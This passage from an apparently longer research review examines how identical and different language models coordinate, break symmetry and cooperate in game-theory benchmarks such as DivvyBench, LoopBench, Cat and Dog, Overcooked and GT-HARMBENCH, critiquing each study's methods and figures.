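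Sinishaw and colleagues told every player that it was facing copies, so their study can't show whether the models used that information. They suggest that knowing about the shared identity hurts players when they have to differ. But the low scores could just as well come from copies having the same habits, and in the direct test by Ballestero and colleagues, models differed slightly more often after being told they were playing a copy.

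A habit of choosing the first-listed action could also explain some of the high scores. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels so that this habit would not look like coordination, but two copies that saw the same rotation would still match by choosing the first action. If the rotations differed, the habit would lead the copies to choose different actions, and their prompts would no longer be identical.

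### Copies that differ more often than a common policy allows

The results of both studies mostly fit the theory of a common policy. Copies match easily but have trouble differing, especially when their policy is nearly deterministic. The high anti-coordination scores of the two hosted models do not fit the theory, at least if both instances of each model had the same input.

With two actions, players who follow the same policy and draw separately can differ at most half the time, so their average score can't exceed zero. They reach this limit in equilibrium. Separate random seeds don't raise the limit, because it already allows each instance to randomize.

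The limit on the score rises with the number of actions because Sinishaw and colleagues score each trial before taking the mean. Suppose the players earn the same amount whenever they differ, and each copy picks one of k actions at random and states a probability of 100% for it. The copies score 1 with probability 1 − 1/k and −1 with probability 1/k, for an average of 1 − 2/k. That is the most a common policy with identical inputs can achieve. Over games with two to ten actions, this limit averages 0.57, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

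Gemini also exceeded the limit, averaging 0.89 over the seven types of two-action game. A model that scored a perfect 1 in six of them and 0 in anti-coordination would average 0.86.

Something must therefore have distinguished the two instances. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the instances "as Players 1 and 2", but also that no player index was available to break the tie, and they do not print the prompts. If the prompts included the numbers, a rule as simple as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 takes the second" would solve the game. A payoff table could also distinguish the instances if it identified one as the row player and the other as the column player.

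Both copies would follow such a rule, so it is still a common policy, but it gives different actions for different inputs. The hosted models' scores are then evidence that they can use a small difference between prompts to take different roles. Several open-weight models apparently had the same cue but failed to use it.

The Battle of the Sexes result also suggests that the instances could tell their roles apart. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88, close to the worst outcome, in which the players fail to match. Copies that ignored their roles and shared a favorite action would have matched. Each instance probably chose the action with the higher payoff for itself, which was different for the two players. Copies that reason the same way can thus choose different actions when their payoffs differ, even in a game where they need to match.

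### Larger teams

Sinishaw and colleagues also had copies play in two opposing teams of two or three. In one of the six types of team game, agents do worse when too many use the same resource. In another, both teams earn a reward only if enough members of each team choose a certain action. The score was calculated as before, but from the two teams' total payoff instead of the pair's.

With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.59 in the game with a required number and 0.51 in the game with a crowded resource. Eight of the other nine models scored below zero in the crowded-resource game and in the team version of the coordination game. With three actions, nearly all scores were negative. Most of the exceptions were in the game with a required number, where the two leading models scored only 0.24 and 0.21.

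This collapse was measured only in small models, because the researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games to save money. The drop from two players to teams also can't be attributed to the number of players alone, since the games had different rules and each was played only eight or nine times. The comparison between two and three actions is cleaner. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that each extra action multiplies the ways a team can split, which makes teammates harder to predict.

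The limit on differing doesn't explain all of these failures. In the team coordination game, both teams earn more when their members split among the actions in similar proportions. If every copy chose the same action, the proportions would be equal, and no copy would need to predict another. Yet Gemma 4 e4B fell from 0.13 with two actions to −0.12 with three. In tasks with several steps, Yuan and colleagues likewise found that copies can fail to converge on a shared target, and that trying to predict one another can make them diverge.

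## How identical agents come to take different roles

Copies that have to act differently need something to tell them apart. Suppose identical processors sit in a ring, each linked to its two neighbors, and have to elect one of themselves as leader. They have no names, and all run the same deterministic program in step. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no such program can elect a leader.

All the processors start in the same state, so they all send the same messages. They therefore all receive the same messages and move to the same new state. This repeats in every round, so if one processor ever declares itself leader, all of them do.

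The processors fail even though they can communicate. Talking doesn't help two copies divide two jobs if both open with "I'll take the first one". It helps only once something else makes their messages differ, such as one copy speaking before the other. Likewise, remembering past moves helps only if the copies' pasts already differ.

Identical agents can take different roles only if something outside their shared program differs between them. One source of difference is private randomness. If each of two copies draws a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and the copy with the higher number takes the first job, they tie only once in a thousand tries on average. The copies can also have different labels, such as numbers or job titles, or different views of the situation, as when one stands on the left and the other on the right. Language-model agents usually have at least one of these differences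 but often fail to use it.

### Eight balls on a table

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench around this problem. Two agents see eight targets, such as colored balls on a table, and have ten steps to collect them all. At each step, both reach for a ball simultaneously, without communicating. They collect a light ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it, and a heavy ball only if both do. If all the balls are light, two agents that never reach for the same ball finish in four steps, while one agent working alone would need eight.

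The main experiments used two instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, with its thinking mode turned off. At temperature 0, the pair never collected eight light balls in time. Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" gave them different prompts but no instructions about which balls to take, and it didn't help. Both still reached for the most obvious ball, and after each collision both changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

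Predicting a partner's move and responding to it, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind, does not stop two deterministic copies from choosing the same ball. If each expects the other to take the red ball, both reach for the blue one. If both foresee that and switch back, they collide on red. However many steps ahead they reason, both stop at the same step and make the same choice.

Random sampling at temperature 0.7 separated the agents some of the time, and prediction then helped with light balls. But after the first step, only about 30% of the predictions were correct. With heavy balls, more than 90% of the predictions were correct, yet the agents did better without predicting. When several balls are equally obvious, each agent's prediction is a separate random draw, so the two predictions can differ.

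Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, has agents reason about the task instead of the partner. Before acting, each agent writes down whether the two have overlapping work or separate parts, and whether each target requires them to act together, split up or work in sequence. It then applies a rule to an order both can work out, such as that of the list. Both agents take the first heavy ball on the list. If the balls are light, the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the next.

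The table shows how often labeled pairs collected all eight balls at temperature 0.7.

| Method | All light | All heavy | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene, no prediction | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner and respond | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Average success across the three tasks rose from 71.1% with prediction to 99.6% with Theory of Scene. The method still needs the labels, since without them it completed only 0.7% of the light-ball episodes at temperature 0 and 12.7% at temperature 0.7. At temperature 0, the names "A0" and "A1" raised success to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. Because the prompt supplies the rule for dividing the balls, these results show that a model can follow such a rule, but not that it would have thought of one.

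A pair without labels could in principle have done almost as well. Two agents that share a policy can avoid every clash only some of the time, but the ten-step limit leaves room for six failed steps. If both agents chose uniformly at random among the remaining light balls, they would finish within the limit 98% of the time, after 5.7 steps on average. If they also took heavy balls in list order, they would complete 95% of the mixed episodes. Unlabeled copies did much worse than this, even at temperature 1, presumably because their choices stayed concentrated on a few balls.

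Giving the agents different views of the table helps them choose different balls but makes it harder for them to choose the same one. When Yuan and colleagues listed the balls in a different order for each agent, pairs that made no predictions completed 92% to 95% of the light-ball episodes, up from 41%. With heavy balls, their success rate fell from 97% to less than 1%, because each agent reached for the top ball on its own list. Theory of Scene still completed at least 92% of the heavy-ball episodes. When the lists differed, the agents often sorted the names alphabetically, which gave them both the same order.

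How badly copies collide depends on the model. Two instances of GPT-OSS-20B completed 93% of the light-ball episodes without any special method. Pairing different models can also help. When a Qwen agent and a Gemma 4 26B agent predicted each other, they succeeded in 84% of episodes across the three tasks, compared with 71% for two Qwen agents and 78% for two Gemma agents. But success fell to 66% when the Qwen agent's partner was a smaller Qwen model, so using a different model isn't enough if that model is weaker.

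### Escaping a loop

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents given no rule for dividing roles could find one. The agents were arranged in rings of 3, 5 or 11, and each had to choose one of two colors, trying to differ from its neighbors. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one neighboring pair must clash. If all the agents start with the same color and each switches to differ from its neighbors, they all switch together and clash again, and this can repeat forever.

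Each agent saw its own identification number, its neighbors' past colors, and its own notes from earlier rounds. The sampling temperature was 1. A ring scored 100% if it had only one clash throughout the 15 rounds and 0% if it never improved on its starting position. OpenAI's o3 scored 58% to 73%, depending on the size of the ring, while the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored 1% to 4%. A hand-written rule that updated each agent's color with 30% probability each round scored higher than both, at 75% to 83%. But o3 almost never added clashes, whereas the hand-written rule did so in 7% to 11% of rounds.

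In its early notes, o3 favored colors that the neighbors weren't using. In later ones, it advised an agent in a clash to "wait one turn before switching to see if neighbors resolve it". This rule can't break the symmetry alone, because nothing changes if every agent waits. Parsaee and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a discovery that breaks the symmetry. In the ring of five that they illustrate, the loop ended because three agents kept their color while the other two switched. Something else must have made some agents wait and others switch, probably random sampling, the identification numbers, or both.

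In a brief test on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that settles who moves by having the agent with the smallest number switch while the others stay. The smaller o3-mini had always failed on that ring, but it escaped the loop in two of three trials after the researchers gave it o3's notes. As in DivvyBench, following a strategy was easier than inventing one. These samples are all small, with five runs per setting in the main experiment.

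### Turning an accident into a precedent

When players meet repeatedly, they can use the first difference that arises by chance to settle into different roles. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller analyzed this in 1990 for players who have no shared names for their actions or roles. Such players randomize until they happen to coordinate, then treat that success as a precedent.

In the anti-coordination game, two copies can each toss a coin to choose an action until their choices differ, and then keep repeating those choices. They fail once on average before this happens, so over ten rounds they average about 9 successes, compared with 5 if they toss a coin every round. Both follow the same policy throughout, but after the first success they take different roles because their past actions differ. The limit on how often copies can differ therefore applies only until the first success.

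*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage because each was trying to yield. The paper tests models in a game based on this situation, in which two agents must swap places through a tunnel with room for only one at its narrowest point. If they block each other, they can try again on the next turn. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast never failed badly, and two instances of GPT-5.2 failed badly in 2% of episodes.

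Matching can require different roles too. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two players each pull one of five levers in each of ten rounds, and score a point when they pull the same one. Each player sees the levers numbered in its own random order, so a convention such as "always pull lever 1" doesn't help. A pair that guesses until its first match and then keeps pulling that lever scores 6.4 points on average. Pairs of Grok instances averaged 6.1, and pairs of GPT-5.2 instances averaged 7.2.

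If the players can see each other's choices, one of them can copy the other's lever. When one copies and the other keeps its own lever, their expected score is 9.2 points. When both copy, they swap levers forever unless they matched in the first round, and their expected score is 2. Programs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for this game averaged 2.3 points when one program played both sides, and 9.2 when programs from separate runs played each other.

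### Conventions that only seem natural

Some players have different roles from the start but no agreement on what their signals mean. In the Cat and Dog game, which Hayler and colleagues took from earlier research, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They share all payoffs. Alice can do one of three things:

- end the game for a payoff of 1;
- remove the wall at a cost of 5, so that Bob sees the animal;
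- use a lamp on Bob's side as a free signal, by turning it on or leaving it off.

Bob earns 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and earns 0.5 if he declines to guess. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. Signaling with the lamp earns 10 if both players read it the same way, but "on" could mean either animal. If they share a reading with probability p and Bob always guesses, signaling earns 20p − 10 on average. This beats removing the wall only if p is above ¾.

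Many models overestimated that probability. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged that there was no reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog and called this the natural convention. Gemini consistently made the same choice, so it could coordinate with itself. Several other models turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

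Models played worse when Hayler and colleagues told them that "an identical instance" of themselves was in the other role, even though a model with consistent habits should find it easier to match a partner that it knows to be a copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the lamp on regardless of the animal. Bob also guessed more often instead of declining. When the lamp is always on, a guess is right only half the time and earns nothing on average. The models acted as if being copies gave them a shared convention, although their own choices didn't follow one.

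Newer models vary widely in this game. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time at any setting.

Before language models became common players, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues had proposed a training method for avoiding arbitrary conventions. In other-play (2020), an agent learns to do well with a partner whose names for things have been scrambled. If J is the players' shared payoff, training looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximizes

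the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over φ,

where φ is a random relabeling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. Suppose two players must pull the same one of ten levers, nine of which pay 1 while the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together can settle on any of the nine. But two agents from separate training runs will usually have settled on different ones, and expect only about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that relabeling can't confuse with another, so other-play chooses it and earns 0.9. In Cat and Dog, the method removes the wall, because exchanging "cat" and "dog" makes any lamp signal worthless.

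Other-play requires someone to specify the game's symmetries in advance. Hayler and colleagues tried a looser version with language models, prompting them to avoid any action based on a convention or division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this prompt, two instances of Grok or of GPT-5.2 removed the wall every time and earned 5.

The same advice backfires when the agents need an arbitrary division of roles. In one game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. With the advice, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, because each agent waited for the other to go first. Yuan and colleagues also tried the advice in DivvyBench, where the success rate rose from 41% to 57% with light balls but fell from 97% to 67% with heavy balls.

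### Programs that find their roles during play

Some of the same researchers soon reported much better results. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had newer models write programs to play cooperative games. Each model had up to two hours to write a program, test it against itself and revise it, whereas models that wrote programs in the earlier study had only one attempt. The researchers told each model in the prompt that its program's eventual partners would come from separate runs, which the model couldn't see.

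The main test was Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which one player has information about the recipe that no other player has. The table shows the published scores averaged over six kitchens. Players gain points for correct dishes and lose points for wrong ones, so a score can be negative.

| Source of the policy | Paired with itself | Paired with separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training by self-play | 171 | −17 |
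| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

In many of the programs, a player's role depends on what it can see in the kitchen. In one by Claude Opus 5, both players run the same decision function, but only the player in the left room can see the recipe, so that player starts the dish. The player in the right room looks at what is already in the pot and adds more of it. In a program by GPT-6 Astra, a player that sees its partner holding a plate assumes the partner will probably serve the dish. It also doesn't fetch ingredients that the partner is already carrying.

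Other programs build a convention from experience, much as Crawford and Haller's players do. In one kitchen, a player who knows the recipe can communicate it to the cook only by placing objects on counters. One program by Claude Fable 5.1 changes its pattern of objects if the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts the wrong dish. In programs by GPT-6 Astra, the cook adapts too. If the signal changes during cooking, the cook treats the change as a sign that it has misunderstood.

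Newer models and the chance to revise both contributed to the improvement. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt outscored the strongest earlier method in nine of ten game settings. In all 30 comparisons, revised programs had a higher average score than first drafts when paired with programs from separate runs. The stated goal also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for a high score in self-play, the more capable models wrote programs that relied more on private conventions.

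The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An episode of Overcooked lasts hundreds of steps, so a program can respond to its partner's moves and recover when they fail to coordinate, whereas each player in Cat and Dog moves only once. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote Overcooked programs that averaged 159 with partners from separate runs, yet it usually gambled on the lamp when it played Alice in Cat and Dog. It also chose its moves directly there instead of writing and testing a program, so game length may not be the only reason for the difference.

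### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in what they require and in how much they interfere with matching.

| Remedy | What it needs | Cost where agents must match |
|---|---|---|
| Private random draws | separate seeds and a policy that spreads its choices | high if used for every choice, none if used only where agents must differ |
| Labels with a rule | a distinct label for each agent and an ordering they share | none in DivvyBench |
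| Different views of the task | someone to vary the inputs | nearly total failure for agents that follow their own list |
| Precedent | repeated play and visible results | some failed rounds at the start |
| Avoiding arbitrary conventions | known symmetries or an instruction | loses payoffs that depend on a convention, and can leave agents waiting for each other |
| Communication | a channel and something that makes the messages differ | the price of the message, such as 5 for removing the wall |

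A label with a rule is the easiest of these to set up when one designer controls all the copies. It is harder when the copies work for different owners, since nobody can assign labels to all of them, and two owners might both call their agent the leader. Precedent and private randomness don't need a common designer, but they do need players willing to accept whichever role they get. In all the games above, the players share one payoff, so neither role is worth more to its holder, but in chicken each owner would want its own agent to be the one that goes straight.

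## Same-model and mixed-model pairings in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, an agent's payoff depends heavily on how inclined its partner is to cooperate. Several research groups have run tournaments in which models play both their own copies and other models, usually without being told which. Cooperative models tend to get higher payoffs with copies. This would happen even if every model followed fixed habits, because a cooperative model's copy is also cooperative. The pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that copies recognize each other, or that a model treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's.

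### Two equal dispositions

Suppose each model cooperates with a fixed probability p, whoever its partner is. Two instances of one model both cooperate with probability p². If the partner runs another model, which cooperates with probability p′, both cooperate with probability p × p′. Across n models with average rate m, mutual cooperation is more common in same-model pairs than in mixed ones by

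Σ(p − m)² / (n − 1).

This is the variance of the models' cooperation rates, so it can't be negative. If A stands for cooperation in the market of Models P and Q, both players cooperate 41% of the time on average in same-model pairs and 9% of the time in mixed pairs.

Switching from same-model to mixed-model pairings makes mutual cooperation less frequent for models that cooperate more than the others, and more frequent for those that cooperate less.

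### Fifteen models in high-stakes stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 one-shot, two-player games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the defense ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. A model reads the story from one minister's side and recommends an action, and in a separate query a model does the same for the other minister. The score is the share of games in which the two choices give the highest possible total payoff.

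The queries contain no information about which model advises the other side, so the researchers didn't need to run mixed pairings. They combined one model's answers for the first player with another model's answers for the second. Recognition can't explain any difference between the two kinds of pairing, because the answers are the same in both.

The table gives each model's score when paired with a copy of itself, then the change in percentage points when its partner is one of the other fourteen models. Scores did not change in a sixth type of game, in which one action is best for everybody.

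| Model | Score with a copy | Change, all games | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88% | −21 | −44 | −8 | −9 | −12 | −11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | −17 | −33 | −5 | +9 | −20 | −12 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80% | −15 | −26 | −7 | −10 | −12 | −11 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −12 | −29 | −6 | +8 | −12 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | −14 | −32 | 0 | +12 | −18 | −6 |
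| GPT-5 Mini | 68% | −7 | −20 | −8 | +10 | +3 | −4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | −5 | −7 | −6 | +2 | −3 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | −7 | +5 | −8 | −3 | −22 | −10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | −4 | −16 | −7 | +22 | +5 | −4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 60% | −3 | −9 | +4 | +21 | −7 | −10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 0 | 0 | +19 | +9 | −23 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | +1 | +4 | 0 | −1 | +6 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46% | +3 | +8 | −5 | +5 | +11 | −6 |
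| Qwen3 30B | 43% | +5 | +4 | +14 | +11 | −5 | −7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35% | +4 | +3 | +10 | +2 | +7 | −9 |
| Average | 63% | −6 | −13 | −1 | +6 | −7 | −8 |

The better a model does with its copies, the more it loses with other partners (correlation −0.98). The models' individual cooperation rates largely explain this pattern, as the results for Claude 4.5 Opus show. It recommended cooperation in about 98.5% of its prisoner's dilemma answers, and the other fourteen models did so in about 55% of theirs. Multiplying these rates gives 54%, which matches its actual rate of mutual cooperation with other models.

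Differences in the models' overall cooperation rates account for about 9 of the 13 points that mixed pairs lose in the prisoner's dilemma. The rest are lost because two different models may cooperate in different stories, while a single model tends to give both sides of the same story the same advice.

Mixed pairs do better in the Battle of the Sexes because one player has to give way, and two instances of the same model both lose if each insists on its own side's option. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points when paired with other models.

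Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the outcomes, using six of the models. In one test, each player was told that the other had promised to take the cooperative action, which in chicken means swerving. If two instances both try to exploit that promise, they crash. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% of games with the promise, and to 38% when the promise was a binding contract.

### Partners who react

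Fixed habits explain less when players meet repeatedly, because a player can respond to what its partner did. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with copies and with one another. Three large models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, always cooperated with copies when they didn't reason and the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". They also always cooperated with each other, in ten runs of each pairing, so having a copy as a partner made no difference.

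Llama-3-8B defected almost every time, whether or not its partner was a copy. Its larger partners soon defected too. The researchers report only how far play was from equilibrium, but those distances imply that the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average. The game's history includes the defections, so the larger model can respond to them without being told what its partner is.

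The researchers call this collapse contagious, but it may depend on the prompt's wording. When they removed the game's name and presented the game as a neutral task, Llama-3-8B cooperated with its copies about half the time, though the rate varied widely between runs.

The paper's title refers to an explanation based on the models' internal computation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos estimated which action each model favored after each layer, or stage, of that computation. The estimate shifted towards cooperation in the late layers, and the final layer partly reversed the shift. Changing one component of Llama-3-8B's internal activity raised its probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%. They also argue that the size of the final reversal matches how much three of the models cooperate when they reason first. That argument fails because it treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation,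 when 0.00 means mutual defection on the paper's scale.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a larger tournament. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and their own copies in 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters, stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves.

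Most of the sixteen models cooperated at least as often with copies of themselves as with other models, and Affonso concludes that same-model cooperation is an upper bound for most models. The evidence is a chart of averages, with no figures for how far each model falls below the bound. A model with fixed habits would cooperate at the same rate with every partner, so a lower rate with other models suggests that models respond to what their partners do.

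Affonso measured these responses directly. The table shows how often five models cooperated after each kind of move by an opponent, across all opponents.

| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Two instances of Gemini 3 Flash that start by cooperating can keep each other cooperating for several rounds. Against GPT-5 Nano, Gemini would almost always stop cooperating after the first round. GPT-5 Nano defects with everyone, so its upper bound is close to zero and is not very informative. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more after a defection, so defectors may get more cooperation from it than its own copies do.

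Affonso's main result is a 48-fold range in cooperation rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine more expensive models that played only against programmed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. GPT-5 Nano also played fifteen other language models, several of which rarely cooperated. The upper-bound finding doesn't cover the nine more expensive models because they never played copies of themselves.

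Cooperation rates also vary widely within companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and its GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, while the rate for Google's Gemini Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several versions. Two agents from the same company can therefore differ more in how often they cooperate than agents from rival companies, and upgrading one of two identical agents can end their cooperation.

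### Why models cooperate in some dilemmas and defect in others

These cooperation rates seem to conflict with *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), which found that recent models defect in one-shot social dilemmas. Two differences between the experiments explain most of the conflict.

One difference is that *CoopEval* used abstract payoffs, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* set its dilemmas in stories about weapons, patients and elections. With the stories, both instances in same-model pairs cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemmas. When Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs, both defected in 91%. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98% mutual cooperation to almost none. Its two instances were as similar as before, so similarity alone can't have produced the cooperation.

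The other is repetition, because a player that defects in an early round can lose its partner's cooperation in later ones. Affonso's prompts were almost as bare as those in *CoopEval*, yet many models cooperated until the last round, when defecting no longer carried this risk. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, and GPT-4.1 fell from 47% to 1.5%. Their last-round behavior agrees with the results in *CoopEval*.

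This account doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.5's behavior as well. The model defected in nearly all of the bare one-shot games, but it still cooperated 56% of the time in the last round of Affonso's games, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. It may have been reciprocating cooperation from earlier rounds. Another reason could be that the 56% covers all ten cooperation games, and defecting isn't always the best choice in those. In one, two players harvest a shared resource that becomes worthless if they take too much, so restraint can be the better choice even in the last round.

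Repeated play doesn't always lead copies of a model to cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated six dilemmas with random payoffs and called the actions "Circle" and "Square". Over 50 rounds, their three larger models cooperated with copies 0% to 39% of the time, depending on the model and the game. Reasoning also reduced cooperation in the version with the original action names, where Llama-3-70B went from full cooperation to almost complete defection. Because cooperation between copies depends on the wording, the number of rounds and whether the model reasons first, the rate in one setting poorly predicts the rate in another.

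### Hidden-role games

In some games, same-model play can't measure a model's skill. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten models in 22 games, six of which have hidden roles. In Werewolves, for example, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the rest try to identify them through discussion. If instances of one model fill both teams, the model wins exactly as often as it loses, however well it plays.

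The share of games won by the werewolves would still be informative, but it depends on both the model's relative skill in the two roles and the balance of the rules. He and colleagues estimated that balance by simulating players who move at random and measuring how much stronger one side was. Their tournament excludes same-model contests and rates each model separately on each side. Of the ten models, GPT-5-mini was the best at finding spies in a game called Resistance, but only average as a spy.

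One model fills every seat on a team, so all teammates are copies. The tournament never compares these teams with mixed ones, so it can't show whether copies make better teammates. In a social dilemma, by contrast, both players can do well or badly together, so same-model results vary from model to model.

### Similar networks

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) measured similarity between models on a scale, rather than only distinguishing copies from other models. The study tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which form 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself.

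Their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' internal representations. At each layer, a model represents a text as a list of numbers. Two models' lists may have different lengths, and the same position can mean different things in each, so CKA compares relationships between texts. It measures the extent to which texts that one model represents similarly are also represented similarly by the other.

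The researchers ran the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages through every model and recorded its activity at the last token of each passage. Let X and Y be the tables of these numbers for one layer of each model, with a row for every passage and each column shifted to average zero. The basic version of the measure is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. Potter and colleagues averaged it over all combinations of a layer from one model and a layer from the other. Even a model paired with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones. Scores ran from 0.106, for two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, to 0.92, for Phi-4 with itself. They repeated the measurement with mathematics problems and factual questions instead of Wikipedia passages.

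Each pair then played four games:

- In word guessing, one player picks a word starting with a given letter and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word.
- In a public-goods game, players put money into a pot that grows by 30% and is shared equally.
- In divide-a-dollar, each player demands part of a dollar, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than a dollar.
- In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two-thirds of the average.

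The last three lasted five rounds, and after each round the players saw each other's choices and reasoning.

More similar pairs did better in all four games. In the fitted trend, the most similar pair made 66% more correct guesses than the least similar pair. The effect was weakest in the beauty contest, where the only equilibrium is for both players to choose zero.

The pairs also did four creative tasks, such as writing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. The two models brainstormed separately, then each wrote a final version using both sets of ideas. The researchers sorted ten outputs per pair into groups that differed in content. Outputs from more similar pairs fell into fewer groups, but writing quality showed no clear trend with similarity.

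Another test compared what a model wrote after seeing both sets of ideas with what it wrote from its own ideas alone. If J is the joint version and S the solo version, their mutual information is

I(J; S) = H(J) − H(J | S),

where H(J) is how hard the joint text is for a reference model to predict, and H(J | S) is how hard it is after the reference model has read the solo text. A high value means that the partner's ideas changed little. Mutual information rose with similarity in all four tasks. This is what one would expect from likeness alone, because a copy's ideas tend to resemble those the model already had.

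Potter and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations. They fitted

outcome = constant + β × similarity + effect of model i + effect of model j + error,

so that a generally strong or cooperative model wouldn't distort β, the effect of similarity. This correction doesn't remove the effect of matched habits. In the market of Models P and Q, each model averages the same score over the two possible partners in the coordination game. The two model effects would therefore be equal, and the regression would credit the whole difference between same-model and mixed pairs to similarity.

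A more direct check added the gap between the two players' numerical choices as a predictor. Similarity still predicted earnings in the public-goods game and divide-a-dollar, and the gap didn't. In the beauty contest, the gap explained the scores and similarity was no longer significant. A small gap is an imperfect measure of compatible habits, though, because two divide-a-dollar players who both demand 80 cents have no gap and earn nothing.

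The public-goods result is harder to attribute to fixed habits. A player's payoff in any one round is the sum of two parts, one depending on its own contribution and the other on its partner's, so the model effects should absorb most of the influence of habits. Similar models may instead have responded to each other in ways that kept contributions high. This experiment also doesn't rule out that they recognized their own style in a partner's written reasoning.

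The advantage of same-model pairs in word guessing is easier to explain by shared habits. Potter and colleagues point out that giving a hint and interpreting one are different tasks, so similarity between the players doesn't guarantee success. But the first player chooses its own secret word. If a model asked for a word beginning with "a" usually picks "apple", its copy can often guess right without using the hint. Rounds without hints would show how much of the advantage comes from this.

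Finally, the researchers tested whether similarity still had an effect after controlling for whether the two models were identical, came from one family or shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and for their difference in size. Similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation, and all the other factors except a shared tokenizer also predicted it. The effect of similarity was small. From the least to the most similar pair, cooperation rose by 0.06 standard deviations on a scale that pooled the four games, and the number of distinct creative outputs fell by 0.09. Only similarity and family had a significant effect on mutual information.

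Similarity in the first third of the layers predicted results best, and Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared basic sense of words and meanings causes the effect. The study can't establish this because it compares existing models, and those with similar early layers may also have learned from similar data.

### How to detect more than matched habits

None of these tournaments separates dependence between copies from matched habits. *GT-HARMBENCH* excludes recognition by design, and its results show how large a gap habits can produce without it. To detect anything more, researchers would have to compare how often two players both cooperate with the product of their separate rates:

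excess = P(both cooperate) − r × c,

where r is how often the first player's model cooperates in that role, measured when it knows nothing about its partner, and c is the same for the second player's model. The roles matter because models may treat them differently. In the Battle of the Sexes, most of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's pairs settled on the option that the first player preferred, whichever model that was.

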